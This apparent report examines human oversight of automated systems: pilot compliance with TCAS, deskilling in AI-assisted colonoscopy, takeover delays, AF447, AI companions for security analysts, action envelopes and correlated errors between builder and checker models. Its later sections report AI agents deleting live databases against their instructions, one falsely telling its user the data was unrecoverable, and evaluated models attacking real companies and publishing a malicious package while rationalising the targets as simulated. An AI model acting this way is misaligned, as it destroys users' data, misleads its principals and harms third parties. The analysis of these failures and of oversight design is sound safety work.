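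Surveyed pilots whose instructors did not announce the advisory beforehand in training appeared to react better in real flights. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* therefore recommends regular simulator sessions with realistic, unannounced scenarios. The survey cannot prove that surprise made the difference, since airlines that use unannounced scenarios may also train their pilots better in other ways. But the advice is plausible, because a pilot who expects an advisory practises flying the manoeuvre but not recognising when to fly it.

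The most common reason for not following an advisory, in 45% of cases, was that the pilots had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. In November 2011, the crew of a Finnair Boeing 757 kept another aircraft in sight and continued to descend despite an advisory to climb. The other crew had correctly begun to descend, and TCAS had to reverse their advisory. Senior pilots also fail to follow advisories. Earlier that year, two management pilots at Hahn Air followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb. They passed an airliner with 50 feet of vertical separation and just over a kilometre of horizontal separation.

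The survey is a poor guide to how often pilots comply. It led to an estimate that crews do not follow about 11% of advisories, but radar recordings suggest a much higher figure. Pilots who chose to answer may be more conscientious than average. Many who climbed too slowly may believe they complied, in which case they need feedback from flight recordings as well as practice.

### Do skills fade when a machine does the work?

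Bainbridge expected operators to lose the skills they stop using when a task is automated. Stephen Casner and colleagues examined this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step, and recognising a failed instrument.

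Casner's team did not test the same pilots before and after years of automated flying, so some of them may never have been good at these tasks. The evidence on handling is also mixed, since *Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Intelligent Machines* (2023) cites research that found a loss of fine motor flying skills. Still, Casner's results suggest that an hour of steering by hand is incomplete practice if the computer still does the navigation.

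A recent, widely reported warning about loss of skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but used it only on some days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months after.

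Rogelberg (2025) reported that Romańczyk suspected the doctors had come to rely too much on the software, but the study itself gives reasons for caution. After Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and they carried out almost twice as many examinations in the second period. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and busier doctors may have worked faster. The decline was also greatest at the centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck.

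Even with the software on, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months before. Either the doctors had become so much worse at finding adenomas that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer of them.

Two studies elsewhere found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before that period and 27.2% after it. These figures are compatible with a small loss but not with one as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies used different measures. *Long-term impact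 of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year Japanese study of 4,712 patients at one hospital, also found no decline in detection without the software.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. With the Norwegian and Japanese results included, the evidence that experienced doctors lose this skill within months is weak. We can infer little from it about people who use such a machine for decades or have never worked without one.

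In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while the software was on. After it was gone, they were at 36.3%, and the difference from their starting point disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for the patients and other factors. The software helped them find polyps but apparently did not teach them to do so without it. An employer who gives beginners such a tool should therefore not count on it to train them.

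### Taking over from a machine

A person who takes over has to notice the request, understand the situation, choose an action and carry it out. Researchers have studied this mostly with drivers in simulators. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers of automated cars five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds decided faster but generally made worse decisions.

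Even without an emergency, drivers in an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when the car asked them to. At 110 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 60 metres in 2 seconds and 800 metres in 26. If designers allow only enough time for the average driver, the slowest drivers will have too little. A driver with both hands on the wheel may also not yet be in full control. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed some 35 to 40 seconds before they steered steadily again.

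Air France flight 447 shows that even several minutes may be too little time to take over from an automated system. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The readings became valid again within about a minute, but by then the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed until its wings lost lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

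Lowering the nose in time would have saved the aircraft. Every airline pilot learns to do this in a stall, but the crew apparently never recognised that they were in one. The French investigators found that the two co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The stall warning was also misleading. At very low measured speeds, the aircraft's computers treated the readings as invalid and switched the warning off. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, as if the correct action had caused the problem.

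The pilots took control at once but failed to read the aircraft's state, which is another of the five abilities. They would have scored full marks on a takeover test that measures only how long someone takes to touch the controls. Practising low-altitude stalls that an instructor has just announced would not have tested their ability to read the aircraft's state either.

### Judging first and seeing the machine's answer afterwards

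An interface can make people think before the machine influences them. Sterz and colleagues use the example of a judge who sees a computer's prediction that a defendant is likely to reoffend. The prediction draws attention to facts that support it, so the judge may read the whole file and still not form an independent opinion. If the interface requires the judge to record an opinion before it shows the prediction, the prediction cannot influence that first reading.

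Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this idea and two related ones in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants changed meals to reduce the carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One design made them choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third made them ask for it. With these designs, people followed wrong suggestions less often than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they still followed some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped the most. People who enjoy demanding thinking also benefited more, so the method may do least for those most inclined to skip the checks.

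Independent judgements can take too long to be practical. In the login example, the software flags 5,090 of 100,000 logins. At five minutes each, judging them independently would take an analyst 424 hours. Raising the threshold so that the software flags fewer than 600 would reduce this to less than 50 hours. A company could also require an independent judgement only for accounts where a wrongful suspension would do serious harm, plus a random one in 20 of the rest. The random cases would also show how well the analyst still does the task unaided.

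None of this is possible when someone must respond to the machine within seconds. A pilot cannot write down an opinion before seeing a resolution advisory, and trying would be dangerous. People also look for ways around safeguards that irritate them, as users of coding agents do when they create rules to stop approval prompts.

### Security analysts and language models

Security analysts are going through this change now. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a ten-month study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to the language model GPT-4, or about seven per analyst each month. Almost a third of the queries were about what a command does, and another 22% were about writing or editing text. On average, then, these analysts used the model as an occasional reference and did not delegate their decisions to it.

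For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Almost all of them considered over-reliance the greatest of five risks, ahead of invented facts and leaked data. A few admitted that they don't always check a model's output. One manager expected people to become complacent and let the model make more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. Some pointed out that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, although others thought these tools are most useful to beginners.

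These are opinions, and people probably under-report their own carelessness. Banstola, Irving and colleagues had better access for *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), because two of them worked as analysts at a university's security centre for about 14 months. The two also built a companion based on a language model. It looks up an alert in the centre's logs and databases, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It cannot change anything, which puts it at level 4 on the ten-level scale. Six colleagues used it voluntarily on 108 alerts.

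At first, analysts hardly used the software's drafts, because the drafts described the results of each lookup in words, which a model can invent. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of every page it had consulted, which the model could not fake. Use rose from almost nothing to 48% of all the centre's alerts in the last four weeks. A new report layout and the analysts' own customised instructions probably also contributed.

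The analysts kept at least part of the companion's text in 91% of cases but its verdict in only 67%. Of the 40 alerts that the companion labeled uncertain, they closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same kind of connection, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. The analysts knew how common these connections were, but the companion had no way to look this up.

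In seven cases the companion labelled an alert malicious and the analyst labelled it harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear error by the companion and the other six matters of judgement. In four of the six, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the disagreement was about how much effort a failed attempt deserves, and better detection would not resolve it.

Banstola and colleagues see signs of healthy vigilance. In one case the model named a suspicious web address that appeared in none of its sources, and the analyst discovered the error by asking where the address came from. But nobody independently re-examined the alerts, so the number of fabrications the analysts missed is unknown. The analysts' corrections also almost always treated the alert as less serious. They made the verdict more serious in only two cases and never added an action that the companion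 had not recommended. If some of the alerts they downgraded were real attacks, the study would have recorded those mistakes as good judgement.

The three main users estimated that the companion saved them 30% to 50% of their time, although they were relying on memory for how long the work used to take. One of them eventually said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." All three had at least six months' experience before they started using it. The centre's next recruits may not get that experience first, and no one has tested how well the current analysts would work without the companion.

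### What the machine has to show

A person can read a machine's state only if the machine displays it. Defender's containment alarmed analysts who did not realise it had caused the restrictions they saw, and general security training would not have told them. A useful display shows the current mode, the actions already taken and what the machine will do next if nobody responds. It should also show when information is missing. That would have helped the crew of flight 447 more than a stall warning that stopped sounding.

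Explanations help when a person can check them. Several of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations and sources, but one warned that a model can reason convincingly towards a wrong answer. An explanation may then make people trust the error more. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a tool for explaining AI decisions that security analysts seldom used and that did not make them more accurate. The companion's screenshots are a better approach because they let analysts confirm a fact without repeating the lookup, but they do not show whether the companion consulted the right pages or drew the right conclusion from them.

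Uncertainty is harder to communicate, partly because people remove it. On 26 of the 108 alerts, the analysts deleted the companion's statements of uncertainty before filing the report. They often had good reason, but later readers will not know there was any doubt. The police at Kenwood High School also received a description that left out the uncertainty.

A machine can also use its uncertainty to decide when to involve a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has one member, the machine proceeds, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, people chose more accurately from such a set than from all the options. But this probability holds only while new cases resemble those the designers used for calibration, and an intruder will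 try to present a case that differs from them.

*Competent in use*, a 2021 white paper by Beyerer on robots for places such as the deep sea and disaster areas, goes further. The robot would continuously compare the task with its own abilities, hand over control when they fall short, and keep the operator informed enough to take over at short notice. The white paper presents this largely as a research goal. A machine that overestimates its abilities will not hand over when it should, and the companion that invented a web address gave no indication that the address might be wrong.

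### Can competence make up for poor design?

The first Lion Air crew to encounter the faulty sensor survived because a third pilot happened to be in the cockpit and gave them the right advice.

The Ethiopian Airlines crew followed the recommended procedure and still could not move the tail. Sterz and colleagues would say the crew had the knowledge but lacked the causal power. More training on the procedure would not have given them the strength to move it. Limiting MCAS to one activation protects every crew, including crews that never work out what is happening.

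Some poor designs also require more attention than anyone can give. *Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Intelligent Machines* describes a search-and-rescue experiment in which people both steered a team of robots and looked for victims on their screens. They did worse with twelve robots than with eight. Employers can select better operators and train them harder, but giving each operator fewer robots will usually help more.

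People still need to be competent even when a system is well designed. The university's analysts knew what students do on their network, but no one had written it down where the companion could find it. Such knowledge is most valuable when the person has time to apply it and the action can be reversed. When seconds matter, training can shorten the delay and make the right response more likely, but people will still vary widely in how they respond, and an unknown number will freeze or misread the situation.

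The takeover test is a way to choose between the two remedies. If an analyst needs four minutes to check a suspension and the software allows one, the company can lengthen the delay, make the suspension easier to reverse or restrict which accounts the software can act on. Another training course would improve the analyst's judgement, but they would still have only one minute.

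## Limits set in advance and checks made by other machines

When software suspends accounts faster than an analyst can check them, the company can decide in advance, without time pressure, which suspensions the software may make. These rules form the software's action envelope. In the login example, a company might let the software suspend at most five accounts an hour, each for no more than 30 minutes, and never an intensive-care nurse's account. Any other suspension needs a person's approval.

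An envelope limits the damage even if nobody knows the machine's error rate. If the machine can suspend at most five accounts an hour, and a wrongful suspension costs at most 500 euros, then wrongful suspensions can cost at most 2,500 euros an hour, even if an attacker triggers all of them. A comparison of expected costs can't guarantee this because it relies on error rates that an attacker can change. In return for this guarantee, the company accepts more misses. For example, an attacker who knows the limit can trigger five false suspensions and then use a sixth account undisturbed.

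Some limits guarantee more than others. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, gives the example of letting self-driving cars drive in any way that leaves each able to stop in time if the car in front brakes as hard as physically possible. If all cars obey a full set of such rules, one can prove that they never collide. But the proof requires complete knowledge of how the system behaves, which nobody has for a computer network under attack. Stock exchanges use a cruder limit, a "circuit breaker" that caps price movements. It requires no model of the market but guarantees much less. Manheim proposes a compromise in which the machine acts at its own speed within limits that people adjust more slowly as conditions change.

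### Levels, roles and criteria

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes rules for deciding which actions belong in an envelope. The proposal distinguishes five levels of autonomy and covers software that AI models write, defend and test.

| Level | What happens | When this is the highest level allowed |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person acts; the machine may supply information | No action is restricted to this level |
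| L1, advisory | The machine proposes; a person decides and acts | No independent check exists, and either the consequences are serious or an adversary can shape the inputs |
| L2, approved | The machine acts after a person approves the action | The consequences are serious or hard to reverse, and there is time for an informed review |
| L3, bounded | The machine acts within an envelope; a person can veto or halt it and audits a sample afterwards | There is no time for review, and the action is reversible or independently checkable; or it meets all but one of the conditions for L4 |
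| L4, full | The machine acts; people learn of it afterwards or never | The action is harmless, quickly reversible, independently checkable and hard for an adversary to influence |

The conditions combine five criteria. Consequence is how much harm a wrong action does. Reversibility is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it. An action is time-critical if it must happen before a competent person could review it. Verifiability depends on whether there is a check that does not share the machine's errors. Adversarial exposure is high if an opponent can influence the machine's inputs, or if the action changes the machine's own training data, alarm thresholds or checks. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of the five, because an error that can be undone does limited harm.

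People have three roles in this scheme. An operator performs or approves individual actions and needs the skill, information and time to do so. A supervisor defines envelopes within the organisation's policy, watches the machine work, and can stop it. An accountable owner decides what the system is for and which actions may reach L3 or L4, and answers for the results. The owner must be independent of the team that builds or runs the models.

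Ghanem argues that most disputes about "human oversight" are about whether a person should approve each action (L2) or set limits in advance (L3). The answer can differ between two actions of the same program. A testing tool may attack an isolated copy of a system at L3 but needs approval for each live target.

The rules are less precise than the table suggests. A detector that blocks network traffic may have no independent check and may take its inputs from an attacker, which would restrict it to L1. But its blocks are urgent and reversible, which would allow L3. Ghanem assigns such blocks to L3 without explaining which condition takes priority. The text also defines an envelope by the reversibility of its actions, but the conditions for L3 allow an irreversible action if someone can check it independently. Each owner decides what counts as "serious" or "quick", so two companies could follow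 the same rules and reach opposite results.

### Blocking, isolating and retraining

Suppose one network address sends 10,000 login attempts a minute, and an analyst would need five minutes to investigate. Ghanem would let the machine block the address at L3, as long as the block expires automatically, the number of blocks is limited, and someone reviews a sample of them later. If 300 office employees turn out to share the address, a 15-minute block will end even if nobody notices the mistake.

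The envelope should also limit renewals, because a 15-minute block that the machine renews 96 times lasts all day. MCAS had the same flaw, since it limited each activation but not the number of activations. An attacker can sometimes fake the source of traffic so that the machine blocks a supplier the company depends on. The company can exclude the addresses of a few such suppliers from automatic blocking and have a person decide whether to block them.

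Isolating a production server, one that staff or customers currently rely on, is harder to undo. Ghanem allows L3 if automatic restoration has been tested, and otherwise requires approval. This makes sense only if restoration reverses the effects of the isolation as well as reconnecting the server. Software can reconnect a shop's server within seconds, but that won't bring back customers who bought elsewhere in the meantime. If the shop loses 2,000 euros a minute and the envelope allows ten minutes, an isolation costs at most 20,000 euros. If it would prevent a million-euro theft, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds 2%. A hospital can't make this calculation as easily, because a patient may miss a dose while the drug charts are offline.

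Like Defender's time limit, automatic reconnection lets an intruder continue if nobody has examined the server before it reconnects. But requiring approval to disconnect the server leaves it connected until morning if nobody is on duty at night. A company therefore needs to know who will be on duty at night before choosing between L2 and L3.

Retraining a detector is riskier than it looks. The company can keep the old version and switch back, but it may not notice that it needs to, because the new version makes every later decision, including those that might have revealed a mistake. An intruder who copies slightly more data each week could teach the detector that large transfers are normal. Ghanem therefore never leaves the decision to retrain to the machine. The accountable owner has to agree first. Before a person approves the update, someone plants test data that would reveal tampering,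 and an independent party tests the new version on data that was not used for training.

Manheim describes a similar attack on software that bans propaganda accounts and learns from live data. An opponent could run accounts that the software correctly bans, but write their messages so that it also learns to ban innocent accounts. To guard against this, the software could stop learning from new data whenever the behaviour of suspicious accounts changes suddenly, until a person has reviewed the change. An attacker who changed the accounts' behaviour gradually would be harder to catch this way.

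### Instructions are not limits

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to show him all changes before making them. The agent deleted a live database anyway, then told him that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually, which he might not have tried if he had believed the agent.

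Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its recovery functions, and developed a planning-only mode for the agent. These measures work even if the agent ignores an instruction. Lemkin's instructions put the agent at L2, but it had the permissions of an L4 agent.

A deletion at the software company PocketOS in April 2026 did more lasting damage. An agent working in a test environment ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at the company's cloud provider, Railway. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

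The volume held both the live database and its backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that a single request could delete both without confirmation, and that the agent's access token was valid far beyond the test environment. The deletion took nine seconds, and PocketOS had to rebuild what it could by hand. Lemkin's agent had similarly ignored its instructions, but he still had an intact copy of his data.

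*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system uses to carry it out. The PocketOS agent selected a step to fix a credentials problem, and its token's permissions allowed that step to cause the loss of the company's data. The paper also notes that direct commands are often easier to log than mouse clicks, but that one command can do much more damage. An organisation can check its own limits by assuming that the agent will ignore every instruction and listing what the agent could still do.

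### A barrier that nobody had checked

Anthropic had intended to isolate its models during security tests in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could search.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that the company found in July when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository for Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems installed the package, and the model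 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the company as real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident from January.

At first, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had been told that they were offline. It withdrew that assessment in September. The models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. When researchers replayed part of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points, so its original decision to stop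 was partly luck.

Effective isolation would have prevented all four incidents, however badly the models reasoned. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on this single layer of defence. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, since an agent whose target is offline may look for another one.

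Prompts should now contain an instruction not to use the internet instead of a claim that there is no internet. If that claim is false, it gives the model a reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise. An instruction still applies if the isolation fails, although the database deletions show why it cannot be the only protection.

### Stopping a machine in time

Ghanem wants a person to keep the authority to halt the machine, and wants organisations to practise halting it and record how long that takes. The time matters because a halt works only if it comes before the harm. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too short for anyone to stop it. The Anthropic runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, long enough to intervene, but the company generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. It has since added software that blocks attempts to leave the test environment,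 ends the run and alerts a person.

The mechanism for stopping models should not depend on those same models. If an attacker has corrupted a model, any check that runs on it may be corrupted too. A simple program can cut the connection when data leaves the test network, without having to judge whether the model's reasons are good. Someone still has to set the program's thresholds and decide to rely on it, which Ghanem treats as part of the owner's job.

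A more sophisticated monitor can do worse if it accepts the reasoning of the model it is checking. Anthropic tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had examined closely. The new live monitors caught this behaviour reliably, and the classifier that reviews commands in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's mistaken argument that everything was simulated.

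### Calculating how many errors escape

Suppose one model writes programs and another checks them. For a task x, let b(x) be the probability that the builder makes a flaw and t(x) the probability that the checker misses a flaw if there is one. If the two err independently on any given task, the probability that a flaw escapes is b(x) · t(x). Averaging over all tasks, written E, gives

P(escape) = E[b · t] = E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t).

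The second step is the definition of covariance, which is positive if the builder and the checker tend to have trouble with the same tasks. People often just multiply the two average error rates, which leaves out the covariance. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee developed the model in 1985 for teams that write the same program separately, and Ghanem applies it to builders and checkers.

Take 1,000 tasks, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard.

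| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder makes a flaw | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Checker misses a flaw | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Programs with a flaw | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Flaws that escape | 2 | 48 | 50 |

The builder leaves flaws in 10% of its programs, and the checker misses 20% of flaws planted evenly across the tasks. Multiplying these rates predicts that flaws will escape in 2% of programs. But the checker misses half of the builder's own flaws, because most of them are in hard tasks, where the checker is weakest, so flaws escape in 5% of programs. The difference of 3 percentage points is the covariance between the two rates across tasks.

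Ghanem calls the actual escape rate divided by the predicted one the coincident-failure ratio:

ρ = P(escape) / (flaw rate × miss rate on independent flaws).

Here the ratio is 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.20) = 2.5. Dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's flaws (50%) by its miss rate on independent flaws (20%) gives the same figure. A ratio of 1 means the checker misses the builder's flaws no more often than it misses anyone else's.

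A high ratio may mean only that some tasks are harder for both models, as in the example, and not that their training gave them the same blind spot. A company could check by giving the builder's flaws to an unrelated checker. If that checker also misses half of them, the flaws are probably just hard to find. The ratio is also a poor way to choose between checkers. A checker that misses 60% of all flaws, whoever made them, has a perfect ratio of 1 but lets flaws through in 6% of the programs.

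An attacker can get more flaws past the checks by choosing hard tasks. On these tasks, 24% of the programs contain a flaw that escapes detection, compared with 5% overall.

### How often independent programs fail together

Decades ago, engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the majority decide each result. This works very well if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran all of them on a million more.

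Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if the programs had failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults the researchers found occurred in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers.

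Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write programs from the same specification, using five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In a million further test cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Changing the tool or the language often made no difference, and 121 pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

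Most of the common failures came from two conditions that require the smallest circle enclosing three points. Many agents instead calculated the circle through all three, which can be larger.

Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for using several programs. However, one program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting one unusually bad program. When two of the three programs make the same mistake, the vote overrules the one that is right.

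*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. On average, 65.9% of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, and failures overlapped more on extreme inputs. Taking a vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of that possible gain.

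Different models therefore make a better group than repeated attempts by one model, and changing the prompt makes little difference. But no combination did better than the best model alone. The strongest pair reached 97%, and one of its members reached 98% by itself. A company may gain more by replacing a weak model than by using it for a second opinion.

### When models judge one another

A checker usually reads another model's work instead of doing the task again. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether such judges favour models that resemble them. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. A measure of similarity has to subtract this chance agreement:

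similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the models agree on 91% of the questions, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues use a version that also counts whether models choose the same wrong answer and how much probability they give it.

Nine models then judged other models' written answers without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because a model that resembles a good judge is often good too. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored ten percentage points higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

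Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, a stronger checker could find more errors overall but still share more of the builder's remaining ones. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in programming, where the strongest models' failures overlapped least with other models' failures. The two results may be compatible, because Goel's group compared models of similar ability, while Nogueira's also compared strong models with weak ones. Both studies used models well behind the best of late 2026, so neither shows how well today's strongest models would check each other.

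Buying the checker from another company is a sensible start, but it is weak evidence that the checker is independent of the builder. Ghanem points out that competing companies train on much of the same public text and code, and sometimes build on the same base model. An attacker who plants bad examples in public code might influence both the builder and the checker. The company using the two models has to measure the ratio for that pair, separately for each kind of flaw, and again whenever either model changes.

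### What deterministic tools and proofs add

Some checkers do not learn from examples. A sanitiser detects forbidden uses of memory in a running program, a static analyser searches code for known kinds of error, and a fuzzer feeds a program unusual inputs until it crashes. A proof checker verifies a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, the written statement of what it should do. Ghanem prefers such tools to language models wherever they exist, because there is no reason to expect them to miss the same errors as a model.

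These tools find only the kinds of flaw they are built to detect. Suppose 30 of the 50 flaws that escaped in the example are memory errors and a sanitiser finds all of them. If the other 20 give users access to the wrong files, such as another employee's salary record, the sanitiser will find none of them, because the program still uses its memory correctly. A fuzzer can likewise miss a data leak that doesn't crash the program. Tests written in advance have the same limit. In the comparison made after the AI Cyber Challenge, reviewers rejected more than a third of the patches that had passed automatic checks.

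A proof gives much stronger assurance, but only about what its specification covers. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a proof of correctness, acknowledged that the proof also relies on assumptions about the hardware, the compiler and the code that starts the system. If a hospital's specification lets every nurse open every patient's record, a proof can show that the program follows this rule, but not whether the hospital should have it.

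Ghanem therefore reserves decisions about the specification for people, and cites the agents' common failures on "hard or ambiguous" parts of the missile specification as evidence. The experiment only partly supports this. The specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles, but the circle error that dominated the results broke a clear requirement, and a better checker could have caught it without anyone changing the specification. The other argument for human authority, that whoever a system serves is entitled to decide what it should do, is stronger.

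### Do human reviewers share the errors too?

The human programmers in the 1986 experiment made the same mistakes as one another, so a critic can object that the argument supports independent checks but not specifically human ones. Ghanem accepts much of this. On this view, human reviewers can resemble one another as long as they don't miss the flaws that the machine tends to make. People and models learn in different ways, so their errors should overlap less than those of two similar models.

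There is little evidence for that expectation. Ghanem cites research in which images altered to fool a classifier also influenced people, but much less than they influenced the classifier, and only under severe time pressure. Reviewing code is a different task, and the models learned it largely from code that people wrote. The students in 1986 and the agents in 2026 both had trouble with geometry, including comparing angles at limited precision. A company should measure its human reviewers with the same ratio, since a person who misses 20% of planted flaws may also miss half of the model's flaws.

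Seeing the machine's verdict first can also destroy a reviewer's independence, so Ghanem wants reviewers to record their own judgement beforehand. One of the proposal's four hypotheses is that this lowers the ratio. Ghanem reports no new experiment but specifies which result would refute each hypothesis.

Two of the other hypotheses concern machine checkers. The first is that a checker from the builder's own family has a ratio above 1, especially for flaws that depend on what a program means. The second is that overlap in training data and methods predicts the ratio better than vendor names do. The experiments on program pairs and AI judges support the first, but nobody has tested it on models that build, defend and attack the same system.

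The remaining hypothesis is that, when a machine takes many actions, auditing a sample of those within well-defined limits catches more errors than approving every action. Its plausibility depends on the kind of error. Suppose an auditor reads 5% of the actions and recognises 80% of the wrong ones. The chance of catching any single error is only 4%, close to the 5% that testers managed late in Anthropic's permission experiment, and the audit comes after the damage. But if the machine repeats the same error 100 times, the auditor has a 98% chance of catching it at least once, and the supervisor can then change the rule behind it. Auditing a sample therefore suits the blocking of network addresses, where errors are small and recur, but it would not have saved the PocketOS database, where a single deletion did the damage.

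## Who is responsible for a delegated decision

When an automated action does harm, someone may have to explain it, pay for the damage or face punishment. Those who might be responsible usually include the person operating the machine, its manufacturer, the organisation that deployed it and whoever set its limits. Who should be held responsible depends partly on what each could have done to prevent the harm.

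### Responsibility without control

Engineers on HAVEit, an EU research project on highly automated cars, used a rule for assigning authority and responsibility in their designs. They distinguished ability (having the skill, time and tools for a task), authority (being allowed to do it), control (influencing what happens) and responsibility (having a duty beforehand and answering for the result afterwards). Under this rule, nobody should have more authority than ability or more responsibility than authority, and whoever has more control should carry more of the responsibility. For example, a small child crossing a road with a parent has little ability to judge the traffic, so the parent decides when to cross and answers for any accident.

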